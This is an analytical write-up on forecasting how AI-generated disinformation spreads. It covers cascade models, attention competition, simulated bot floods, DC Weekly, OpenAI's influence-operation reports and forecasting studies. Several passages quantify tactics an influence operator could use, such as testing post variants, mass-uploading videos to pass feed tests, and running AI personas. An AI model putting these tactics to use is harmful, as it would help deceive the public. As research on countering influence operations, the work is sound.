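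To find the best version of a post, an operator has to show each version to many people. If every account has 100 followers, an R of 0.9 means an activation probability of 0.9 per cent, and an R of 0.5 means 0.5 per cent. Suppose the operator shows ten versions to 1,000 people each, and one version has an R of 0.9 while the others have an R of 0.5. The best version should get about 9 reshares and the others about 5 each, but chance typically moves these counts by two or three, so the best version gets the most reshares only slightly more than half the time. If 5,000 people see each version, it gets the most about 95 per cent of the time, but the test then uses 50,000 exposures.

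If an operator can reach 100,000 people, showing all of them one version picked at random leads to about 1,800 reshares on average. Testing ten versions on half of the audience and then showing the winner to the other half leads to about 3,900. An operator with 500 followers can't run this test, so easily made variants are most useful to people who already have a large audience.

A ranked feed may test posts for an operator who has no followers. In an earlier example, a platform showed each new video to 1,000 strangers, and to 100,000 more if at least five of them reshared it. A video with an activation probability of 0.3 per cent passed that test 18 per cent of the time. If the operator uploads ten such videos separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 86 per cent, even though all ten have the same activation probability.

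OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a work report in which Chinese operators proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid ads and continually testing topics, formats and audiences.

One batch of posts suggests that reach depends more on the account than on the wording. In a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen got 57, from an account with 827 followers. Six posts can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the account, but wording alone would need a very large effect to explain a roughly 2,600-fold difference in views.

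### Competition for attention

In the calculations so far, a post's chance of success doesn't depend on how many other posts there are. But people have limited time, so beyond some volume, additional posts reduce the attention that others get.

Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012), in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, simulated a network of users who can pay attention to only part of what they receive. Each user keeps a list of recent posts, which drop off after a limited time. The researchers compared the results with 120 million retweets by 12.5 million Twitter users, according to a university news release, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012). As on Twitter, a few memes went viral and most disappeared, although no meme in the simulation was more appealing than another. When the researchers left out either the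 limit on attention or the structure of the network, the results no longer matched the data.

This finding supports both sides of the argument about easily made content. If luck largely decides which posts succeed, making more posts creates more chances of success, even when the new posts are no better than the old ones. But limited attention restricts how many posts can succeed. Alessandro Flammini, one of the researchers, compared the system to an ecosystem that can feed only so many animals, where newcomers survive only if others die.

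An increase in the number of posts can lower R, the infectiousness of the typical post, even with the same kind of posts and the same people. Suppose the members of a community publish 100 new posts in a week and reshare 900 times. The average cascade then contains ten posts, counting reshares, which corresponds to R = 0.9. If AI raises the number of new posts to 300 and people still reshare 900 times, the average cascade contains four posts and R falls to 0.75.

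The arithmetic also implies that R is close to 1 whenever new posts are rare compared with reshares. Models of competing memes produce this result without tuning. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* calls it "competition-induced criticality" and finds that it persists when the model includes realistic networks and users who differ in how active they are and how long they remember posts.

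A single operator's loss depends on what share of the competing posts are the operator's own. Suppose the members of a community reshare 1,000 times a day in total, spread over 10,000 equally appealing posts, so each post gets 0.1 reshares on average. An operator then adds more posts of the same appeal.

| Operator's posts per day | Operator's reshares if posts are independent | Operator's reshares if the community's total stays at 1,000 |
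|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 909 |

The fifth assumption causes little error for an operator with 100 posts, which compete almost entirely with other people's posts, but it fails badly for an operator with 100,000, whose posts mostly compete with each other. Full Fact's 45 claims in three months are a tiny share of what British Facebook users could see, so a forecaster could probably add up 45 separate forecasts with little error from competition. The error would be larger in a small group that several operators flood at once.

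The total could still grow if people like the new posts enough to spend more time online or reshare more. But evidence on topics suggests that the limit is real. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* finds that over the years popular topics have kept reaching about the same peak, but have risen and fallen faster and replaced one another more often. The paper explains this with a model in which topics compete for attention as species compete for food. If posts behave the same way, a larger supply would shorten the life of each hit and leave its size about the same.

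### Simulated floods

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2019) simulates a deliberate flood of posts on a network of 10,006 Twitter accounts, each following an average of about 180 others. Each account's feed holds only the 15 most recent messages. At each step, an account either publishes something new or reshares a message from its feed, with equal probability. It is more likely to reshare a message that is appealing, recent or shared by several of the accounts it follows.

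The researchers then added about 500 inauthentic accounts that publish only low-quality messages, and compared the average quality of messages in ordinary users' feeds with and without these accounts. They varied how widely ordinary users followed the inauthentic accounts, how appealing their messages were, and how much exposure each message got.

When each ordinary user had a 1 per cent chance of following each inauthentic account, and so followed about five of them, a 32-fold increase in the exposure of bad messages cut average quality to below 70 per cent of its original level. Making every bad message irresistible cut it to about 70 per cent. Raising the chance of following to 10 per cent, or about 50 inauthentic accounts per user, cut quality to less than half its original level without either of the other tactics. With all three tactics at their maximum, quality fell to 30 per cent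 of its original level. Followers also enlarged the cascades of bad messages the most, and even irresistible messages did not spread as far without them.

Contrary to the usual advice on choosing seeds, the inauthentic accounts did less damage when they concentrated on gaining well-connected followers than when their followers were random. The bad messages competed for space in the same few feeds, displaced one another and did not reach most users.

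Reach also grew more slowly than reshares. Among messages from inauthentic accounts, ten times as many reshares brought only about six times as many viewers. Scaling reach in proportion to reshares would therefore overestimate the reach of the largest cascades.

The simulation measures the quality of whole feeds and does not forecast the reach of a particular post. It has no moderators, nobody unfollows an account that posts too much, and the ranking rule is much simpler than a real platform's. Still, it models flooding, appeal and followers together, and followers mattered most.

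### DC Weekly

DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, is the clearest before-and-after case of an operation adopting AI. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything the site published, including 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The operators copied articles from other websites nearly word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a slant. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included GPT-3's notes about its instructions.

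The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change as in its busier period before it. Output had dropped in the two months just before the change, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, and in a survey experiment they were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

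None of this shows that AI made the site's stories spread further. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look like a working newspaper. Among them, the operators planted over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The most successful one claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media accounts repeated it, and so did members of the US Congress.

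The calculation with many independent posts describes this case poorly. The operators used cheap text to make a single source more believable, rather than publishing thousands of invented stories and waiting for one to take off, and people with large audiences then spread the stories. In the model, the cheap articles would raise the activation probability of a few stories, and the members of Congress would be very influential accounts that became active.

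Cheap content also made the site easy to replace. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several similar sites.

### Operations that OpenAI detected

OpenAI has published the most regular series of reports on influence operations that use AI. It rates many of the operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own community. A category 2 operation appears on several platforms but still has no real audience, a category 3 operation reaches several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 operation gets coverage in mainstream media. A category 6 operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence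 Ops* (2024).

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), scored above 2. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' engagement or reach. The table below adds later cases from the two OpenAI reports already mentioned and three others from the company: *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

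| Operation, likely origin and date of report | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", Russia, October 2025 | Main X account had 172 followers, and no post got more than 4 retweets | 2 |
| "Nine–emdash Line", China, October 2025 | Little or no engagement, often only from the operation's own accounts | 2 |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries, February 2026 | Fewer than 10 reactions on a typical Facebook post, but some articles on Argentinian news sites | Low end of 4 |
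| "No Bell", Russia, February 2026 | About 3,000 followers on the largest Facebook page, but articles on African news sites | Low end of 4 |
| "Fish Food", Russia, February 2026 | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Top of 3 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", China, June 2026 | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia, August 2026 | Few views on most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low end of 3 |

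The two operations with the highest ratings had almost no success on social media. They reached category 4 because news websites published their articles, which a model of reshares can't represent. Such ratings can also change with new evidence. In 2024, OpenAI put "Stop News" in category 3 because British websites seemed to be its partners. It lowered the rating after other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add articles to those sites.

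"Stop News" also shows how unevenly a ranked feed can distribute views. Its TikTok channel, which featured an AI-generated newsreader, had about 1,900 followers and 56 videos. The most popular video got 63,300 views, about 33 times the number of followers, and the least popular got 87. OpenAI found no sign that people had reshared the operation's videos, so even the most popular one would count as a failure in the Independent Cascade model.

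The largest volume in the reports comes from a Chinese law enforcement unit. According to a progress report that one of its members used ChatGPT to polish, the unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts got more than 300 shares or comments, a success rate of less than 3 in 1,000. The volume helped in one sense, because 100 posts at that rate would probably have produced no successes. But the figures come from the unit itself and may include shares by its own accounts.

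In the same unit's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 cheap accounts within days. The most-viewed picture that OpenAI found had 108 views.

OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and that it manages to detect. The Chinese unit also used models on its own computers, and OpenAI learned of its activities only because one person asked ChatGPT to edit documents. An operation convincing enough to pass as genuine may never appear in any report, so the table probably includes too many clumsy ones. OpenAI also sells the technology, which gives it some reason to stress that other factors drive engagement. Outsiders can check its public view counts but not which cases are missing.

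### The dispute over supply

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about the effect of generative AI on misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false content was already plentiful and cheap to make, that most people saw little of it, and that those who consumed a lot of it did so because they wanted it. On this view, demand and distribution limit how far false stories spread, so making more of them changes little.

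Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, made a similar point about distribution in an interview with Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but they would struggle if they could not get content in front of people in a credible way. He also warned against complacency.

Their argument fits a simple formula, in which the direct reshares of an operator's posts equal total exposures multiplied by the chance that a person who sees a post reshares it. If total exposures are fixed, ten times as many posts get a tenth of the exposures each, and total direct reshares stay the same. OpenAI's cases mostly fit this account, as does the simulation in which followers mattered more than flooding.

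Cheap content can still change both the chance of a reshare and the number of exposures in the formula. Testing variants raises the chance of a reshare enough to double the total in the example with 100,000 people. The number of followers no longer fixes the number of exposures, because a ranked feed can show a post to anyone. The TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos and the eight accounts in Full Fact's sample drew millions of views.

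Those accounts probably did better than most of the operations in the table because they made what viewers wanted to watch. Comments about electricity auctions or praise for Russia's role in Africa attract fewer people, however little they cost to make. This supports the claim of Simon, Altay and Mercier that demand matters, but it weakens the conclusion that supply does not, because a person with a video generator can now meet existing demand much faster.

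Others expect autonomous agents, such as the malicious AI swarms discussed earlier, to remove the limit on distribution as well. CASA's *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, a summary of that research, describes the central risk as false consensus, not only false content. Such agents would not need a post to go viral, so a low reshare count would be weak evidence that they had failed.

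Recent evidence shows that the supply of AI-generated content is growing and that state operators use AI routinely. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in social media posts from the 2024 US presidential election. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian propagandists have used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, but notes that it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Neither source measures how far the posts spread.

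The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents can cheaply win real followers. Suppose one person runs 100 AI personas in Britain, and each gains 500 followers that none of the others has. With an activation probability of 0.4 per cent and R = 0.3, a claim posted by all of them would get 200 direct reshares and about 286 in all, five times the forecast for the decoration-tax page. Verifying the accounts would cost about $10 if every code worked. Winning the followers would cost more, and by August 2026 few of the operations in OpenAI's reports had found a cheap way to do it. The Facebook pages in "Trolling Stone" typically had a few hundred followers each, and many of the accounts in "Tech and Tariffs" had few or none.

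## Forecasts tested against real cascades

The model may forecast well even if its five assumptions are wrong, because their errors can cancel. Researchers can check by comparing its forecasts with real cascades. The result depends on whether they are forecasting which seeds produce larger cascades, the average cascade size, the distribution of sizes, or the size of one particular cascade.

### Blogs and the distribution of sizes

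A simple cascade model did best on blogs. In *Cascading Behavior in Large Blog Graphs*, Leskovec, McGlohon and colleagues (2007) collected about 2.4 million posts from some 45,000 active blogs, mostly from August and September 2005. They counted a link from one post to an earlier one as a step in a cascade. They simulated about two million cascades on the network of blogs that had linked to one another. Each cascade started at a random blog, and every blog that had just posted had one 2.5 per cent chance of drawing in each neighbouring blog. This is the Independent Cascade model with the same probability on every link, except that a blog can join the same cascade more than once.

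The simulated cascade sizes agreed closely with the real ones. The seven most common shapes were also the same, but two of them swapped places in the ranking.

The test was easy, though. Leskovec and colleagues tried several probabilities before settling on 2.5 per cent, and they built the network from the same links that made up the real cascades. About 97 per cent of those cascades were single posts that nobody linked to, so any model with a low enough probability would get most of them right. The average blog had fewer than three neighbours, so at 2.5 per cent a post would lead to about 0.07 follow-up posts on average.

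The simulated cascades also became too large to match the real ones when the researchers favoured popular blogs as starting points. A forecaster usually knows where a post started, and it is often somewhere popular, like the decoration-tax page.

A model can match the distribution of reshare counts perfectly and still fail to predict how far any one post spreads. In the earlier example of a hundred fake videos, 99 got ten reshares each and one got 9,010. A forecaster who predicts exactly those numbers but picks the wrong video as the hit gets the distribution right but is off by 9,000 reshares on two videos. Researchers often score such forecasts with R², the share of the variation in size that the forecast explains. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that gives every video the average of 100. The forecaster who picked the wrong hit scores about −1, so predicting the average would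 have been better.

Several different models can also match the same distribution of cascade sizes. Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019), in *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, simulated retweeting among about 595,000 users. They gave each post its own infectiousness, which faded slowly, and limited how many recent posts a user could see. The simulated sizes matched the real ones well, even when the researchers shuffled the links, used an artificial network, or made the fading ten times slower or twice as fast and adjusted the maximum infectiousness to compensate. A good match therefore doesn't show which network or rate of fading is right, although both could change the forecast for a particular page.

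### True and false news of equal size

There is also favourable evidence about false posts specifically. An earlier study of Twitter reported that false news spreads farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. But false stories had larger cascades, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain. When Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of the same size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

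The Independent Cascade model produces this pattern when two kinds of post differ only in infectiousness. Suppose every account has 100 followers, nobody follows two accounts in the cascade, and the cascade ends with four accounts. Those accounts made 400 attempts to spread the post, of which three succeeded and 397 failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, any particular cascade of this size has probability p³ × (1 − p)³⁹⁷, whether one account activated the other three or each activated the next. Raising p changes how common four-account cascades are, but not the share that have each shape. Counting the possible cascades gives 38 per cent chains and 6 per cent stars.

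Juul gives the same reasoning for the SIR model in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* and reports simulations in which cascades of equal size had the same shapes at different levels of infectiousness. The result is exact only if everyone has the same number of followers. If some accounts have many more, a cascade that passes through them contains more failed attempts, and p no longer cancels out.

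False news apparently does not spread more deeply than true news in cascades of the same size. This is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that a false story needs a different activation probability but not a different model. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander describes warning users about stories that have passed through long chains of readers, which would make sense if false news did spread more deeply at a given size. Given the finding, Juul instead recommends that platforms reduce the average infectiousness of false news.

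The finding gives weaker support to the model itself. Juul and Ugander compared cascades of true and false news with each other but not with forecasts, and other models could make the two look alike. The shapes also depend on reconstructed reshare paths, which DeVerna and colleagues found to be unreliable for large cascades of true and false news. When Juul and Ugander compared videos, pictures, news and petitions, differences in shape remained among cascades of equal size, so changing infectiousness alone would not make a model of petitions fit videos.

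Sharma, He and colleagues (2021) applied the Independent Cascade model itself to fake and true news on Twitter. They used a mixture of versions of the model, each with its own probabilities, so different cascades could come from different versions. They aimed to find ways to intervene against fake news, which requires a good description of past cascades more than a forecast of the next one.

### LiveJournal and measured infection rates

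Unlike Leskovec and colleagues, who chose their probability because it fitted, Pei, Muchnik and colleagues (2015) measured theirs in *Exploring the Complex Pattern of Information Spreading in Online Blog Communities*. For each user involved in spreading posts on LiveJournal, a blogging site with about 9.6 million users, they calculated the share of that user's friends who had passed the posts on. They then ran an SIR model 100 times from each real starting point, with every infected user active for one round. This amounts to the Independent Cascade model with a separate activation probability for each sender.

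The simulations produced too many medium-sized cascades, and too few that stopped at one user or became very large. About 90 per cent of real cascades ended after a single step, compared with roughly half of the simulated ones. The mismatch remained when Pei and colleagues used a separate rate for each link, and when they excluded cascades that involved any other kind of spread. They concluded that the problem lies in the mechanism of epidemic models.

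Part of the mismatch may arise because they averaged the 100 simulated sizes for each starting point and treated the average as the model's outcome. Suppose a post stays with one user in 60 runs and reaches 21 users in the other 40. The average is 9, a size that never occurred. Averaging can produce medium-sized cascades and remove very small and very large ones, even if the model is exactly right. It could also distort the number of steps. The Digg study compared simulated and real cascades directly, so it is stronger evidence that assuming independent chances gives the wrong sizes.

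The LiveJournal data are stronger evidence against the assumption that posts travel only along known links. Only 26.8 per cent of the spread occurred between friends. Users linking to their own earlier posts accounted for 31.1 per cent, and the remaining 42.1 per cent was between users with no friend link, many of whom probably belonged to the same community pages. Even excluding self-links, friendships account for only about 39 per cent of the spread, so a forecast with the correct activation probability for every friendship would still have missed most of it.

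### Before publication

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues tested forecasts of how far a post will spread on Twitter, given only the post and its seeds. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language sites, trained their models on the first three weeks and forecast retweet counts for the last week. Their best method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can use any information about a tweet or its author. They did not use the Independent Cascade model.

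Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the author, such as follower count, gave about 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the author's last 200 tweets raised R² to 0.42, and to 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete information. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the other features together.

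The average is therefore a useful benchmark for the decoration-tax video. A forecaster can calculate it from the page's own history, without a follower network or activation probabilities, so an Independent Cascade forecast has to be more accurate to justify the extra data. A new account has no history, so for many disinformation accounts the forecaster would have to use weaker information. Martin and colleagues also removed tweets that a classifier rated as spam, which may have excluded some of the accounts most relevant to disinformation.

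Forecasting an average is much easier than forecasting a single cascade. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study in which a model's average forecasts matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but its forecasts for individual cascades had an R² of only 0.34. An official can thus expect a far better forecast of how widely a page's videos typically spread than of how widely tomorrow's video will spread.

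Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of seven million accounts to find out how much of the remaining error is luck. They used an SIR model that they call essentially the same as the Independent Cascade model. If all posts were about equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the network, the seed and the infectiousness exactly could do much better than any real forecast had done. Small errors in the estimated infectiousness, or slight differences in how infectious posts were, reduced accuracy substantially. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy is close to what they had achieved on real tweets.

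The decoration-tax example shows why knowing the exact activation probability helps so much. If the probability is known to be 0.4 per cent and R is 0.3, the forecast is 57 reshares, and chance typically moves the actual total by only about 11 in either direction because the page's large following averages out most of the luck. Doubling the probability would raise the forecast to 200, so most of the uncertainty for a page like this one comes from the probability.

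Luck matters more for ordinary accounts when R is near the threshold of 1. For a cascade that starts from one account, the standard deviation of its size is about equal to the average at R = 0.5 and about three times the average at R = 0.9. This may be one reason why differences in infectiousness made the simulated cascades harder to forecast, since the most infectious posts also vary the most in how far they spread.

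### Watching a cascade begin

Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before a post is published from "peeking", in which the forecaster first watches part of the cascade. A peeking forecast can be accurate without explaining why a post succeeds, because posts that are doing well tend to keep doing well.

In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues tested whether a cascade's early spread predicts its later growth. They studied 150,572 public Facebook photos from June 2013, each reshared at least five times, and used the first five reshares to forecast whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Their classifier was right 79.5 per cent of the time.

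A forecast's accuracy score depends partly on the question. Fewer than 3 per cent of the Twitter cascades that Martin and colleagues studied had ten or more retweets, so always answering "fewer than ten" would be right over 97 per cent of the time without distinguishing large cascades from small ones. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a question with two equally common answers. The table compares their results with the best forecast made before publication.

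| Question | What the forecaster has seen | Score for a simple guess | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many retweets will a tweet get? (Martin and colleagues) | Nothing after publication | R² of 0 | R² of 0.48 |
| Will a photo go from 5 reshares to 10? (Cheng and colleagues) | First 5 reshares | 50% | 79.5% |
| Will it end in the top or the bottom quarter? (Cheng and colleagues) | First 5 reshares | 50% | 92.6% |
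| Which of ten copies of a photo will spread furthest? (Cheng and colleagues) | Early reshares of each copy | 10% | 49.7% |

The 92.6 per cent is higher than the 79.5 per cent only because the question leaves out the photos in the middle, which are the hardest to classify. None of the percentages can be compared directly with R², which depends on how far the forecasts are from the actual values.

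Speed was the most useful information, with measures of timing alone giving 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.7 per cent for facts about the original poster and 55.8 per cent for the content of the photo and its caption. Whether AI made an image is part of its content, so knowing this might add little once the first reshares are known, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The classifier was over 80 per cent accurate on photos from pages and just under 70 per cent accurate on photos from individual users.

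The comparison of ten copies is the closest of these tests to ranking seeds, because the photo is the same and only the uploader, the time and luck differ. The copies spread very unequally, and the classifier found the largest cascade about half the time. But it needed the early reshares, which a planner choosing seeds would not have.

The copies also seem to have affected one another. For photos with at least ten copies, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the same photo through different cascades. The tenth upload of a fake video will probably spread less than the first, contrary to the assumption that posts spread independently.

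Li and colleagues estimated each post's infectiousness, which is closer to the model's own input than raw early observations are, from its first 50 retweets. They then tested whether the estimate helped a random forest identify the cascades that would end up in the top 30, 20 or 10 per cent. The comparison classifier used only how many people had joined early and how many contacts they had. Adding infectiousness usually helped more than adding information about the communities involved, and using both worked best.

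The estimates were poor. In simulations, where the true infectiousness was known, they explained only 5 per cent of its variation. In a logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, they did not significantly predict which real cascades went viral. Such estimates may help to separate more promising posts from less promising ones, but putting them into the formula 1/(1 − R) would give very inaccurate sizes whenever R was close to 1. Li and colleagues also tested only 1,272 real cascades, although over 960,000 in their data got at least one retweet. Most posts never produce enough early reshares for the method to work.

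### Adding a clock

The forecast for the decoration-tax video also depends on timing. The video has 52 reshares, and the model predicts a total of about 57, with almost no chance of reaching 104. Yet about half of the Facebook photos that reached a given size went on to double. The forecast of 57 assumes that the page's followers have finished reacting, but the Independent Cascade model can't show whether they have because it doesn't track elapsed time.

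Self-exciting models, also called Hawkes models, include one. Each reshare raises the rate of further reshares for a while, and the effect then fades. At time t the rate is

rate(t) = Σᵢ Rᵢ × φ(t − tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time of post i, which is either the original or a reshare, Rᵢ is the average number of direct reshares that post causes, and φ describes how quickly those reshares arrive. Posts from accounts with more followers can have a larger Rᵢ.

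Suppose the 52 reshares all came within six hours, and earlier videos from the page got half of their direct reshares in that time. Another 40 direct reshares should then follow, for a total of 80. With R = 0.3, the forecast for all reshares would be 80/0.7, or about 114, twice the forecast that ignores timing. The true total would probably be higher, because people who have already reshared have had less than six hours to influence their own followers.

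*SEISMIC* (2015) is an early model of this kind for tweets, with public software and data. *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018) proposes another and reports better forecasts than *SEISMIC* and a third model, TiDeH. The 2018 model also needs much less observation time than TiDeH. In it, every reshare starts its own independent group of later reshares, much as in the Independent Cascade model when no follower sees the post from more than one person. The forecaster needs to know when people reshared, but not who follows whom.

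The models' main limitation is that they need this record, which does not exist before publication. Like the Independent Cascade model, they also do not account for outside events. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* points out that such events, as well as social influence, can trigger resharing. If a newspaper writes about the decoration tax on the third day, a forecast based on the first six hours will be too low.

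### Models that include generative AI

A modeller can add generative AI to any of these models, for example with a term that makes people who see a false post more likely to forward it. The result then depends on how the size of that term was chosen. If the modeller assumes that AI raises the decoration-tax video's activation probability from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, the page gets 50 direct reshares, R rises to 0.375, and the total rises from 57 reshares to 80. This 40 per cent increase follows entirely from the assumption. The same calculation with the flagged posts on X gave between 44 and 66 reshares, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

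A model can include a feedback loop in which the generator produces more posts whenever people forward more. The modeler also has to choose how strong that loop is, and without data on real posts, a simulation can show only what would follow from that choice.

*Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling* copies part of a real network and simulates how misinformation spreads through it. The account that started the real cascade had about 100,000 followers, but the copy had only about 10,000 users. To compensate, the researchers multiplied every infection probability by the same constant, settling on 3 after trying a range of values. That multiplier largely determines how many people the simulated post reaches, so the simulation can't independently forecast reach. It could still help compare messages if the true probabilities differ from the simulated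 ones by about the same factor for each message.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) models how phrases spread on MoltBook, a site where AI agents post. It counts a cascade when at least two agents use the same phrase of two to five words, and treats the earliest post with the phrase as the seed. One of its models estimates how an agent's chance of adopting the phrase changes with the number of earlier exposures. These rates come from real posts by agents, but people may respond to repetition quite differently. Agents that run on similar language models may also choose the same phrase without copying it from each other, especially if it has only two words.

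The tests on human cascades described above all used posts from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. To test the Independent Cascade model directly on AI-generated disinformation, researchers would need to estimate the activation probabilities from earlier posts and record their forecasts before new posts appeared. The sample would have to include posts that hardly anyone shared, since fact-checkers and volunteers mostly notice widely shared ones. Researchers should also compare the forecasts with the simplest baseline, the average number of reshares on each account's previous posts.
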